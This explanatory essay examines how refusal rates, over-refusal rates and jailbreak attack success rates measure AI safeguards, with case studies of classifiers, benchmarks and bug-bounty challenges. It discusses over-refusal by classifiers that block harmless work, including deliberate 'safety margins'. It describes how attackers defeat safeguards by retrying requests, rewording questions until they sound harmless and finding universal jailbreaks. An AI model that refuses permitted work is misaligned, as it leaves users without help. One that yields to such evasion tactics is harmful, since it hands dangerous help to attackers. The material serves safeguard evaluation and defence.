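# Refusal rates and jailbreak robustness as measures of how far safeguards reduce misuse risk

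## The argument from safeguard tests to lower misuse risk

Misuse of an AI system means using it to cause harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, concentrates on misuse in chemistry, biology and computer hacking, where the harm could be especially large. Companies that build such models try to prevent misuse with safeguards, technical or procedural measures to keep users from getting dangerous help. Before releasing a model, they test it with its safeguards in place, counting how often it declines harmful requests and how often hired attackers get past them. They cite the results as evidence that the released model carries less risk than it would without safeguards.

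### The main kinds of safeguard

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides safeguards into three groups. System safeguards apply to people who already have access to the model, access safeguards stop dangerous people from getting access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. These groups don't include measures against theft of the model.

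Refusal training changes the model itself, so that it declines certain requests or answers them only in general terms. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes this training for ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs code for users. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons and to withhold detailed, practical help on "dual use" topics, which are relevant to both legitimate research and weapons work.

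A classifier is a separate automated check that reads inputs, outputs or internal signals and can block a response. ChatGPT agent uses two in sequence. A fast one checks whether a passage concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines which category of biological threat, if any, the response falls into and whether the user may see it. Together they cover user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. OpenAI tuned them to catch as much dangerous content as possible and accepted that they would sometimes block harmless work, an error known as over-refusal. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company warned in September 2026 that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, might also halt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

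Other checks review what users have already done. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs more powerful classifiers offline to find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a system to give help that its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI scans conversations with ChatGPT agent, passes suspicious ones to human reviewers and bans users who try to make a biological weapon. A ban does little if the user can open a new account the same day, which identity checks help prevent. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses both bans and identity checks. The developer suspends accounts that keep sending suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans them, and reports the worst cases to the authorities.

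A developer can use restricted access to loosen safeguards for people it has vetted, or to keep a whole model from the general public. OpenAI planned a programme that would give approved biodefence and life-science customers detailed answers on dual-use topics, though still no help with weapons. Google took the second approach with Gemini 4 Argon for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

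Developers can patch safeguards after someone finds a way around them. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that pays for reports of jailbreaks, adds them to the training data, and updates the model and its classifiers every 24 hours. Such patching requires the developer to host the model. Once a company publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can run a copy without the company's classifiers, bans or patches.

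### Risk with and without the safeguards

The unmitigated model has no safeguards and answers every request. The mitigated system is the same model with the safeguards it has on release. Many publications call these "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation", or call the first "helpful-only". Developers often train a model to be useful and to refuse in the same process, so an unmitigated version may not exist until somebody makes one. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point this out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, and add that the unmitigated version should be at least about as capable as the released one on harmless subjects. Otherwise, testing it would understate the harmful capabilities that the safeguards block.

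Clymer and colleagues compare three levels of risk: the risk if nobody releases the AI system, the risk if the developer releases the unmitigated model, and the risk if it releases the mitigated system. Two subtractions matter:

- Reduction due to safeguards = risk with the unmitigated model − risk with the mitigated system
- Increase due to the release = risk with the mitigated system − risk with no AI system

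Safeguards can remove most of the risk that a model would add and still leave an attack more likely than it was before the model's release. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1% with no AI system, 5% with the unmitigated model and 1.5% with the mitigated one. The developer could truthfully report either that the safeguards removed 3.5 of the 4 percentage points the model would have added, or that the release made the attack 50% more likely.

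Testing only the mitigated system reveals neither difference. If the system gives little dangerous help, the safeguards may have blocked it, or the model may not have been capable of much. Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI therefore want developers to report tests of the model with and without safeguards, and they distinguish four outcomes.

| Unmitigated model | Mitigated system | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
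|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Refuses consistently | Minimal risk; probably safe even with published weights |
| No dangerous capability found | Often complies | Possibly safe now; stronger safeguards needed before a more capable model |
| Dangerous capability | Refuses consistently | Possibly safe as a hosted service with restrictions; the weights must stay secure |
| Dangerous capability | Often complies | No release of any kind without stronger safeguards |

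They tried the scheme on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which were mild enough that the models almost never refused them. To measure refusals, they had a model rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied with roughly 10 to 15% of these requests, but o1 scored at least 70% on the multiple-choice questions and Gemini about 45%. An attacker who got past the refusals would therefore have found much more chemistry knowledge in o1, even though the two models had similar refusal rates. These figures are weak evidence, since 10 to 15% of 39 requests is four to six, and FAR.AI's own summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, calls the cut-offs for acceptable risk arbitrary.

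The same gap appears in a larger exercise with human participants. OpenAI gave novices two one-hour quizzes on producing a biological agent, one with search engines but no language model and the other with ChatGPT agent and its safeguards on. For one biological agent, the average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. For another, it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect and found none, so a moderate effect is still possible. The study is reasonable evidence on whether the product helps novices, but it doesn't show that the safeguards caused the result, because no group used the model without them.

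Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, removed hacking-related material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. In October 2026 it reported that the model scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the measures scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Readers need both scores to judge what the filtering achieved. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. If they are right, filtering lowered the score by 9.5 points but left most of the ability in place, and the model still did better than its predecessor.

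Bowen and colleagues treat both test results as lower bounds, because better prompting might draw more capability out of the unmitigated model and new jailbreaks might draw more out of the mitigated system. Subtracting one lower bound from another gives no bound on the difference. If the testers worked hard on the unmitigated model and only briefly on the safeguards, the subtraction will overstate how much the safeguards help.

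Bowen and colleagues also consider the objection that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, so there is no need to test refusals if the unmitigated model can do nothing dangerous. They answer that the refusal test shows whether the safeguards are ready for a more capable successor. That is a sensible reason to run it, though by giving it they concede that one test can be enough for the current release. However, the claim that safeguards lowered the risk is a comparison, so it needs evidence on the model both with and without them. A second objection is that building a helpful-only version creates a model worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can manage this risk.

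### Why the question became pressing in 2025

Until May 2025 Anthropic released every model under the baseline protections of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger protections to more dangerous capabilities. It then released Claude Opus 4 under the next level, AI Safety Level 3, before it had determined whether the model needed the stricter protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the aim as making its models harder to use for catastrophic harm. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI made the same precautionary choice for gpt-5-thinking. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports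 that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons.

By September 2026 OpenAI had stopped hedging about its models' hacking capability. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level. According to OpenAI, Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes delays to parts of the model's development and release while the company strengthened and tested its protections. OpenAI then released the model broadly. A developer cannot argue that a model like this is too weak to do serious harm, so the case for release has to rest on the safeguards.

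### The argument in five premises

The inference from safeguard tests to lower risk needs five premises.

1. The unmitigated model would raise the risk of a stated harm.
2. The test requests and test attackers resemble those in the threat model, the developer's account of who might cause the harm, by what steps and with what resources.
3. In the tests, dangerous help was rare or costly to obtain.
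4. That difficulty would stop or delay enough real attackers.
5. The result holds after release.

The conclusion is that the safeguards have lowered the risk enough. Clymer and colleagues build a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence for each claim, and it includes a counterpart to each of these premises.

Premise 1 establishes the risk that the safeguards are supposed to reduce. Clymer and colleagues base it on tests of dangerous capabilities. If it is false, the release may still be safe, but not because of the safeguards. Developers did not determine whether it was true for the precautionary releases of 2025, so the size of any risk reduction was also undetermined.

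Premise 2 depends on how narrowly the developer defines the threat model. Clymer and colleagues use the example of a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They ask for test attackers who are more competent than that on average, have comparable resources and earn large sums for success. A good result against such a team supports a claim about novices but is much weaker evidence about a well-funded expert group. The threat model also determines what counts as a failure. Anthropic directs its Level 3 measures at extended help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and does not aim to block single, commonly available facts or every narrow jailbreak. A tester who extracts one such fact has therefore not refuted the company's claim. Because the measures target these weapons, passing Anthropic's tests also does not show that a system resists hackers.

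Safeguard tests directly measure only premise 3. Refusal rates, attack success rates and the hours needed to find a jailbreak are different measures of it, and a system can look strong on one and weak on another.

Premise 4 concerns how attackers respond to safeguards. If a safeguard stops 99 of every 100 attempts, an attacker who can retry freely, with the same chance each time, needs about 100 attempts on average to succeed. If a script can make those attempts in an afternoon and the project takes months anyway, few attackers will give up. In its argument for ChatGPT agent, by contrast, OpenAI expects an attacker to need the model persistently for weeks or months, which gives reviewers time to notice and ban the account. Clymer and colleagues make this reasoning quantitative by comparing the time needed to evade safeguards with the time attackers are willing to spend.

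As for premise 5, a released system faces far more people than any test team, and one person who finds a jailbreak can share it with the rest. Clymer and colleagues have their developer keep testing after release and correct the deployment within a month once the estimated risk approaches the limit. They chose the month arbitrarily and acknowledge that it would be too long if a jailbreak let somebody cause large-scale harm within days.

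Judging whether safeguards lower risk "by enough" requires a limit that no safeguard test can supply. Clymer and colleagues have the developer set this limit in advance, as an amount of expected harm. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents their work as one of several ways to connect test results to such a limit. In the invented example above, the release raised the yearly chance of an attack by half a percentage point. With the same test results, the release would pass if the limit were one point and fail if it were a quarter of a point.

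## What a refusal rate measures

The refusal rate is the simplest measure of how seldom a system gives dangerous help in a test:

Refusal rate = requests that the system declines or blocks ÷ requests in the test

Before calculating a refusal rate, a tester has to choose which requests to use, which safeguards to leave running, and what counts as a refusal. Any of these choices can change the same model's refusal rate by many percentage points.

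### The requests

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had a very high refusal rate in one biology test and a low one in another. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design tasks, with targets ranging from ordinary human proteins to toxins. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of the tasks, more than any other model. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) includes 398 biology prompts that a model should refuse when an ordinary user sends them, and Kimi K2.6 refused fewer than 30% of those. The teams also used different graders and instructions, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap. Neither figure reliably shows how the model handles biology in general.

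OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes results on "production benchmarks". The company built these around hard cases that its existing models handled poorly, because those models already scored near the maximum on its older tests. OpenAI therefore warns readers not to take the failure rates as typical of ordinary use.

An average over many requests can also hide a gap in one subject. The four models that refused the most BioTIER prompts, all from Anthropic, refused about 94 to 96% of them. Of the prompts these models wrongly answered, 42 to 45% were on a single topic, which Marshall and colleagues keep secret. These four models answered up to 83% of the prompts on that topic, and most of the 52 models in the study answered all of them. An attacker who needs help only with that topic would be refused far less often than the average suggests.

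### The safeguards left running

OpenAI ran its production benchmarks on a model that had gone through refusal training, but without the classifiers and other system-level safeguards around it. The results are evidence about one layer of protection, and the released product may block more.

Marshall and colleagues instead counted a block by the developer's filter as a refusal, so their results can change whenever a developer adjusts a filter. On 2 July 2026 they retested four models, only weeks after first testing them, with the same prompts and graders. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, and nearly all its refusals now came from a filter outside the model, whereas none had in the first test. GPT-5.5's rate had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's had stayed at about 95%. A refusal rate from launch day may therefore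 reflect safeguards that the developer has since changed.

### What the grader counts

On its production benchmarks, OpenAI measures the share of responses that are "not unsafe", meaning they contain nothing its policies forbid. An answer too vague or incomplete to be harmful counts as not unsafe, though few people would call it a refusal.

Weidener and colleagues sorted responses into finer categories. Across all their models, 29.1% of responses were open refusals, 1.1% were deflections, 15.8% gave partial help with caveats and 1.3% contained nothing usable. The refusal rate is 30.2% if only open refusals and deflections count, and 47.3% if partial help and unusable responses count too. Half of the 18 leading models often hedged but still helped with the riskiest tasks, which a grader who records only "refused" or "answered" would miss.

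### Rates over ordinary traffic

OpenAI also uses a method called deployment simulation to forecast how often a new model will produce forbidden content in everyday use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, the company took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model write the last reply instead. An automated grader then checked the new replies. The sample included only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out those with images or other media.

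OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break the harassment policy. To check the method, it also simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real record. The median error was a factor of 1.2, and errors were larger for rarer kinds of content.

This is useful evidence about ordinary users but weak evidence about a determined attacker. Suppose a service sends a billion replies and one person obtains 1,000 dangerous ones. That adds only 0.1 to the rate per 100,000, and a random sample of 100,000 replies has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. The old conversations also contain what people wrote to GPT-5.5. An attacker facing the new model can reword a request after each refusal and may find a weakness that no old conversation exposed.

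### Over-refusal and the classifier threshold

A classifier typically gives each request or response a score for how dangerous it looks, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones that resemble them. The over-refusal rate measures the second effect:

Over-refusal rate = harmless requests that the system declines or blocks ÷ harmless requests in the test

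Harmful requests are so rare that, even with a low over-refusal rate, nearly all blocked requests can be harmless. A hypothetical service might receive a million requests, ten of them harmful, and use a classifier that blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. That means blocking nine or ten harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones.

Now suppose that the developer lowers the threshold so that the classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. It then blocks about 20,000 harmless requests. It blocks four times as much traffic as before, 2% instead of 0.5%, but on average it stops 9.9 harmful requests instead of 9.5. The change may still be worthwhile if a single missed request could contribute to a catastrophe. But the number of blocks can't be used to judge whether it is worthwhile, because almost all the extra blocks were of harmless requests.

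OpenAI reports that its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those for previous models. To estimate how much harm this prevents, one would need to know how much of the additional blocked activity was actually harmful. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards inconvenience harmless users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

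### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers deliberately set to block many requests it considered probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and says it made the margin much larger than for any earlier launch (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). When a classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to a weaker Claude model. The user may still get an answer, so a tester has to decide whether to count the block as a refusal.

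Later that month, Anthropic trained another classifier after Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards and a US government order led to the model's suspension. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic says the technique had given access only to routine defensive security work. If so, the classifier raised the refusal rate for both the technique and ordinary programming while directly preventing little harm.

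Anthropic replies that a margin also helps against jailbreaks, many of which get only slightly past a classifier. A slight bypass yields dangerous help if the classifier blocks only clearly dangerous requests, but something harmless if it also blocks a wide band of harmless requests. Blocking those harmless requests can therefore prevent harm during an attack, even if it prevents none in ordinary use.

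This is a good argument about minor bypasses, and it means that over-refusal can have some benefit. It doesn't extend to a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests and so defeats the safeguards in both the margin and the dangerous zone. Anthropic also illustrates the margin only with diagrams and gives no measurement of its width, so outsiders cannot tell how large a bypass it would catch.

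For biology, the company began with an even wider margin. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted content and retrained the classifier on them. It announced the update in early August. In its tests, the update cut the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 can now answer many more everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

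Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use research content, but didn't report how much the classifier misses. If the check was sound, most of the requests blocked earlier were harmless, and the refusal rate for biology dropped sharply with little loss of protection. Anthropic defends starting with a broad classifier by saying that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed general access to the model by weeks or months.

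### Tests that count both errors

A system that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test with only harmful requests. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by pairing 500 harmful prompts with 500 harmless ones on similar subjects. The harmful prompts concern weapons, political violence and crime, and experienced red teamers wrote them to get past safeguards.

One of the benchmark's two scores is the average risk score. For each harmful prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about the response, such as whether it names specific ingredients for a weapon. Three language models answer each question by majority vote. The response's score is the percentage of "yes" answers, so a response with half the dangerous details counts as half a failure. The model's score is the average over all prompts. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a later version that also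 covers Korean models, gives more weight to questions about more serious harms.

The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Lower is better on both scores, and the results for four of the 26 models show how differently developers had balanced them:

| Model | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
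| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.6 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score but refused more than a fifth of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's o1 came fairly close on risk and refused about a quarter as many harmless prompts. A test with only harmful prompts would have ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first without measuring how often it refused harmless ones. The scores are less informative about a persistent attacker, because each prompt is a single fixed message with no follow-up.

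Scale AI, where Knight and colleagues developed the benchmark, has since added private prompts and tested newer models. The best (lowest) average risk score on its leaderboard, *Fortress*, is now about 8.2. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning scores 20.5 and Meta's Muse Spark scores 20.2, both worse than the 13.0 of the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table of over-refusal scores stops at models from mid-2025, so readers can't tell whether a newer model has a low risk score because it is better at recognizing dangerous requests or simply because it refuses more.

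BioTIER also tests for both errors, using 398 prompts that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, the highest share of any model, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Marshall and colleagues found that its mistaken refusals clustered in harmless subjects close to dangerous ones, such as biosafety, so the model was stricter about some areas of biology than others.

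SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that developed BioTIER, used it to test GPT-5.6 Sol after the model's limited release in June 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts.

OpenAI's own figures for the same model look much better. Without the outside classifiers, 94.3% of its responses to the most severe biology prompts and 91.1% of its responses to dual-use prompts were "not unsafe". GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, at 95.8% and 92.6%. The new model was clearly better on harmless prompts, avoiding over-refusal in 98.9% of cases, compared with 91.7% for GPT-5.5.

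The two sets of results are compatible. BioTIER's graders record a failure whenever a response contains the substance of what the user asked for, even if the response is inaccurate or the developer's policy allows it. The prompts that a model should refuse also include 149 on dual-use research. Marshall and colleagues would let verified scientists have answers to these, and a developer might reasonably give some of those answers to ordinary users. SecureBio's summary also doesn't specify which of OpenAI's filters were active during the refusal test, although OpenAI had switched them off for the earlier capability tests.

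The 66% figure is good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol answered many questions that SecureBio thinks it should refuse, but much weaker evidence that the answers would help someone build a weapon, since nobody graded their quality. Marshall and colleagues describe a BioTIER result as an upper bound on access to information. That bound can hold only for people who ask directly, because the team tried no jailbreaks.

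### The chance of a different answer

A single refusal is also only one of the answers the model could have given. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Many products choose partly at random among the likely tokens, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. Some testers remove the randomness with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, but they then see only one answer per request and don't learn how likely the others were.

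Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, tried to measure those other answers. They define the harmful reachability of a prompt as the total probability of all harmful continuations up to a given length:

H(x) = sum of p(y | x) over every continuation y that a judge labels harmful

Here x is the prompt and p(y | x) is the probability that the model responds with y. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, making it infeasible to add up all their probabilities, so Kapoor and colleagues kept at most the two most likely tokens at each step and stopped after eight tokens, which leaves at most 2⁸ = 256 beginnings. They used another language model to judge which beginnings were harmful, then added up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

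They applied the method to 100 harmful requests and four small models with published weights. Under the ordinary test, which uses greedy decoding, all four models looked equally safe because none gave a harmful answer to any request. But average harmful reachability was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, about a hundred times the 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B. It was 0.004 for the two Qwen models.

Suppose a model begins a refusal with probability 0.8 and a harmful answer with probability 0.2. A tester who uses greedy decoding always gets the refusal and records a refusal rate of 100%. A user of a product that samples at random would get the harmful answer about one time in five, and an attacker can ask again after a refusal.

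Kapoor and colleagues checked their measure against full answers. They combined 30 of the requests with 18 known jailbreak templates, drew 100 answers for each of the 540 combinations and had a different model judge them. Combinations with higher reachability tended to produce harmful answers more often. The rank correlation was between 0.53 and 0.73 depending on the model, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reachability therefore helps identify which refusals are fragile.

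The exact probabilities are less reliable. Eight tokens are too few for detailed instructions, so the judge can assess little more than whether the model has started to comply. The team acknowledges that a different judge might produce different figures. Dropping unlikely tokens also leaves out some probability, so the true total could be higher even with the same judge. The experiment is a poor guide to how often GPT-5.6 or Fable 5 would give harmful answers, because the models tested were small and had no classifiers around them.

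The method also requires access to token probabilities. Outside testers often lack this access for commercial models, but they can repeat each request instead. Marshall and colleagues ran every BioTIER prompt ten times on each model. All 52 models refused at least seven times out of ten on only ten of the 398 dangerous prompts, and all ten times on only four. Even ten refusals in a row are limited evidence that a model reliably refuses a prompt, since a prompt with a 20% chance of a harmful answer on each run would still get ten refusals about 11% of the time.

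## What an attack success rate measures

Most refusal tests send each request once and record the answer. An attack success rate comes from tests in which a person or a program tries to get past the safeguards:

Attack success rate = attacks that obtain harmful help ÷ attacks tried

An "attack" can be a single attempt or everything a tester tries for one harmful request. Testers also choose how many attempts to allow, whether to report the average result or the worst one, whether attackers can continue a conversation after a refusal, and who or what grades the responses. These choices can make the same model look very weak or very strong.

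### Rates per attempt and per request

Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at each of ten harmful requests and gets one harmful answer to each request. The attack success rate is 1% per attempt, since ten of the 1,000 attempts succeeded, but 100% per request, since every request was answered once. The rate per request is the relevant one when an attacker can keep trying.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found published research that compares success rates based on one response per request with rates based on the most harmful-looking of many. One team reported that its new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31% for an older method. The team drew 392 responses to each request for the new method and graded only the most harmful-looking one, but drew a single response for the older method. If a request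 has only a 1% chance of a harmful answer on each draw, 392 draws will produce at least one about 98% of the time. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the new method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then measured how often repeating a request gets a harmful answer without a jailbreak. They took 160 requests from another study and put each one to a small Llama 2 model 50 times, with a lot of randomness in its answers. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The original study had reported 31% for asking the same model once and 88% for its best jailbreak. The two studies did not use identical graders, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But a jailbreak that gets 50 tries should count as effective only if it does better than repeating the plain request 50 times.

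They conclude that two attack success rates are comparable if both estimate the same quantity and both tests measure it accurately. The comparison of 392 draws with one draw fails the first condition.

### Repeated attempts

If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and one attempt doesn't affect the next, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. With p = 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success after 100 attempts and a 95% chance after 300.

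However, an average of 1% doesn't have to mean that every request has a 1% chance. Here are three invented systems with the same average and the share of requests that would succeed at least once:

| Chance of success on each attempt | After 1 attempt | After 100 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every request | 1% | 63% | 95% |
| 10% for one request in ten, zero for the rest | 1% | 10% | 10% |
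| 100% for one request in a hundred, zero for the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Retrying doesn't help an attacker against the last system, where one request in a hundred always succeeds and the others never do. A tester who tries each request once would give all three systems the same score, and would have to try each request several times to tell the systems apart.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect in Llama 2 when they varied how randomly the model chose its words. At most settings, a single answer had about a 20% chance of being harmful on average. But the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 49 tries rose with the randomness. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, and many of those succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

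Testing every request thousands of times is expensive, so some researchers try to predict the result from fewer attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1, and fits the curve to a few attempts per request. A few attempts can't distinguish a chance of one in 10,000 from zero, but an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in the first case and no chance in the second. Predictions for large numbers of attempts therefore depend heavily on the assumed curve.

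Researchers disagree about how the attack success rate grows with the number of attempts. In some experiments, failures have followed a power law, in which each doubling of the attempts removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining failures. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), this happens when enough requests have a very low chance of success on a single attempt. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that failures fall by a power law under some conditions and exponentially, which is much faster, under others. The model in *Escaping Alignment* (2026) predicts no clean power law. A developer that has tested 100 attempts per request therefore shouldn't be confident about the success rate after 10,000.

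### Errors by the grader

Somebody or something has to decide which attacks succeeded, and mistakes change the rate in a predictable way:

Measured rate = s × a + f × (1 − a)

Here, *a* is the true success rate, *s* is the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and *f* is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, with a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates can still be 46% and 60% if the grader recognises 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures on the first system, but recognises 90% and miscounts 30% on the second. Reporting the grader's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

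False successes matter most for strong safeguards. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time and the grader counts 2% of failures as successes, the measured rate will be about 3%, and most of the recorded successes will be errors.

Graders make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two graders often mistook Claude 2.1's way of answering safely for harmful help, an error they rarely made with other models. Some jailbreaks cause a model to produce nonsense, which a grader may count as a success. Cruder graders only check for typical refusal phrases and count every other response as a success. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, that method gave higher success rates than a language model acting as judge.

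An attack success rate can mislead even if every response is graded correctly, because getting a model to answer a permitted request doesn't bypass any safeguard. The 160 requests in Chouldechova and colleagues' repetition test were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one only asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers judged only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

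### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers with generated attacks and human attackers, and the results depended heavily on the test. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote rules describing permitted and restricted content, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained classifiers on the examples. One classifier checks the user's input. Another checks the answer while the model is writing it and can stop it partway through.

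The most quoted result comes from an automated test with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts targeting ten questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary of the research, 86% of the prompts worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its refusal training alone, compared with 4.4% when the classifiers were added.

Anthropic has described the fall in attack success from 86% without its classifiers to 4.4% with them as a 95% result, in two senses. In the 2025 summary, 95% means the share of all attempts that failed (100 − 4.4 = 95.6%). In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it means the share of otherwise successful attacks that the classifiers stopped (1 − 4.4/86 = 94.9%). The two figures are so close only because most of the attacks worked without the classifiers. If 10% had worked without them and 4.4% with them,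 the first figure would still be 95.6%, but the second would be 56%.

Sharma and colleagues had removed the prompts that failed even on a helpful-only model, so the 86% doesn't represent jailbreak attempts in general either. They also tested a sample of prompts that human attackers had written in an earlier exercise. Only 16% of those produced a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, probably because the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. The rate was 14% for Claude with refusal training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Attacks on Claude with refusal training alone therefore succeeded 86% of the time in one test and 14% in the other, although the classifiers cut the success rate by about 95% in both.

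That earlier exercise ran for two months. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail that a helpful-only model gives. Nine met that standard on more than six questions. Over 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question and four contained an answer to the hardest, so a different choice of ten questions could have changed the result considerably.

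The participants attacked a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. The automated test used a later version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Together, the two findings don't show that a practical system withstood 3,000 hours of human attack.

The grader was also easier to beat than the classifiers. It gave points for each expected detail in an answer, and the most successful participants earned them mainly by getting very long answers or by rewording questions until they sounded harmless. Sharma and colleagues think that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than those of a helpful-only model. If so, the reports overstate how much dangerous help people obtained.

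The software developer Simon Willison made the opposite complaint. He was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. He has a point, especially about attackers who are missing only one piece of information. But Sharma and colleagues were concerned with non-experts, who would need reliable help with nearly every step.

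In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version with eight questions on chemical weapons to the public. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but then four participants did. Anthropic classified one of their methods as a universal jailbreak and another as borderline. In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions.

Whoever finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it and share it, so one in 300,000 interactions is not a negligible success rate. Anthropic points out that its challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants got immediate feedback from an automated grader, while a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to learn whether they were right. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in a real attack it could have patched them.

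### The second generation

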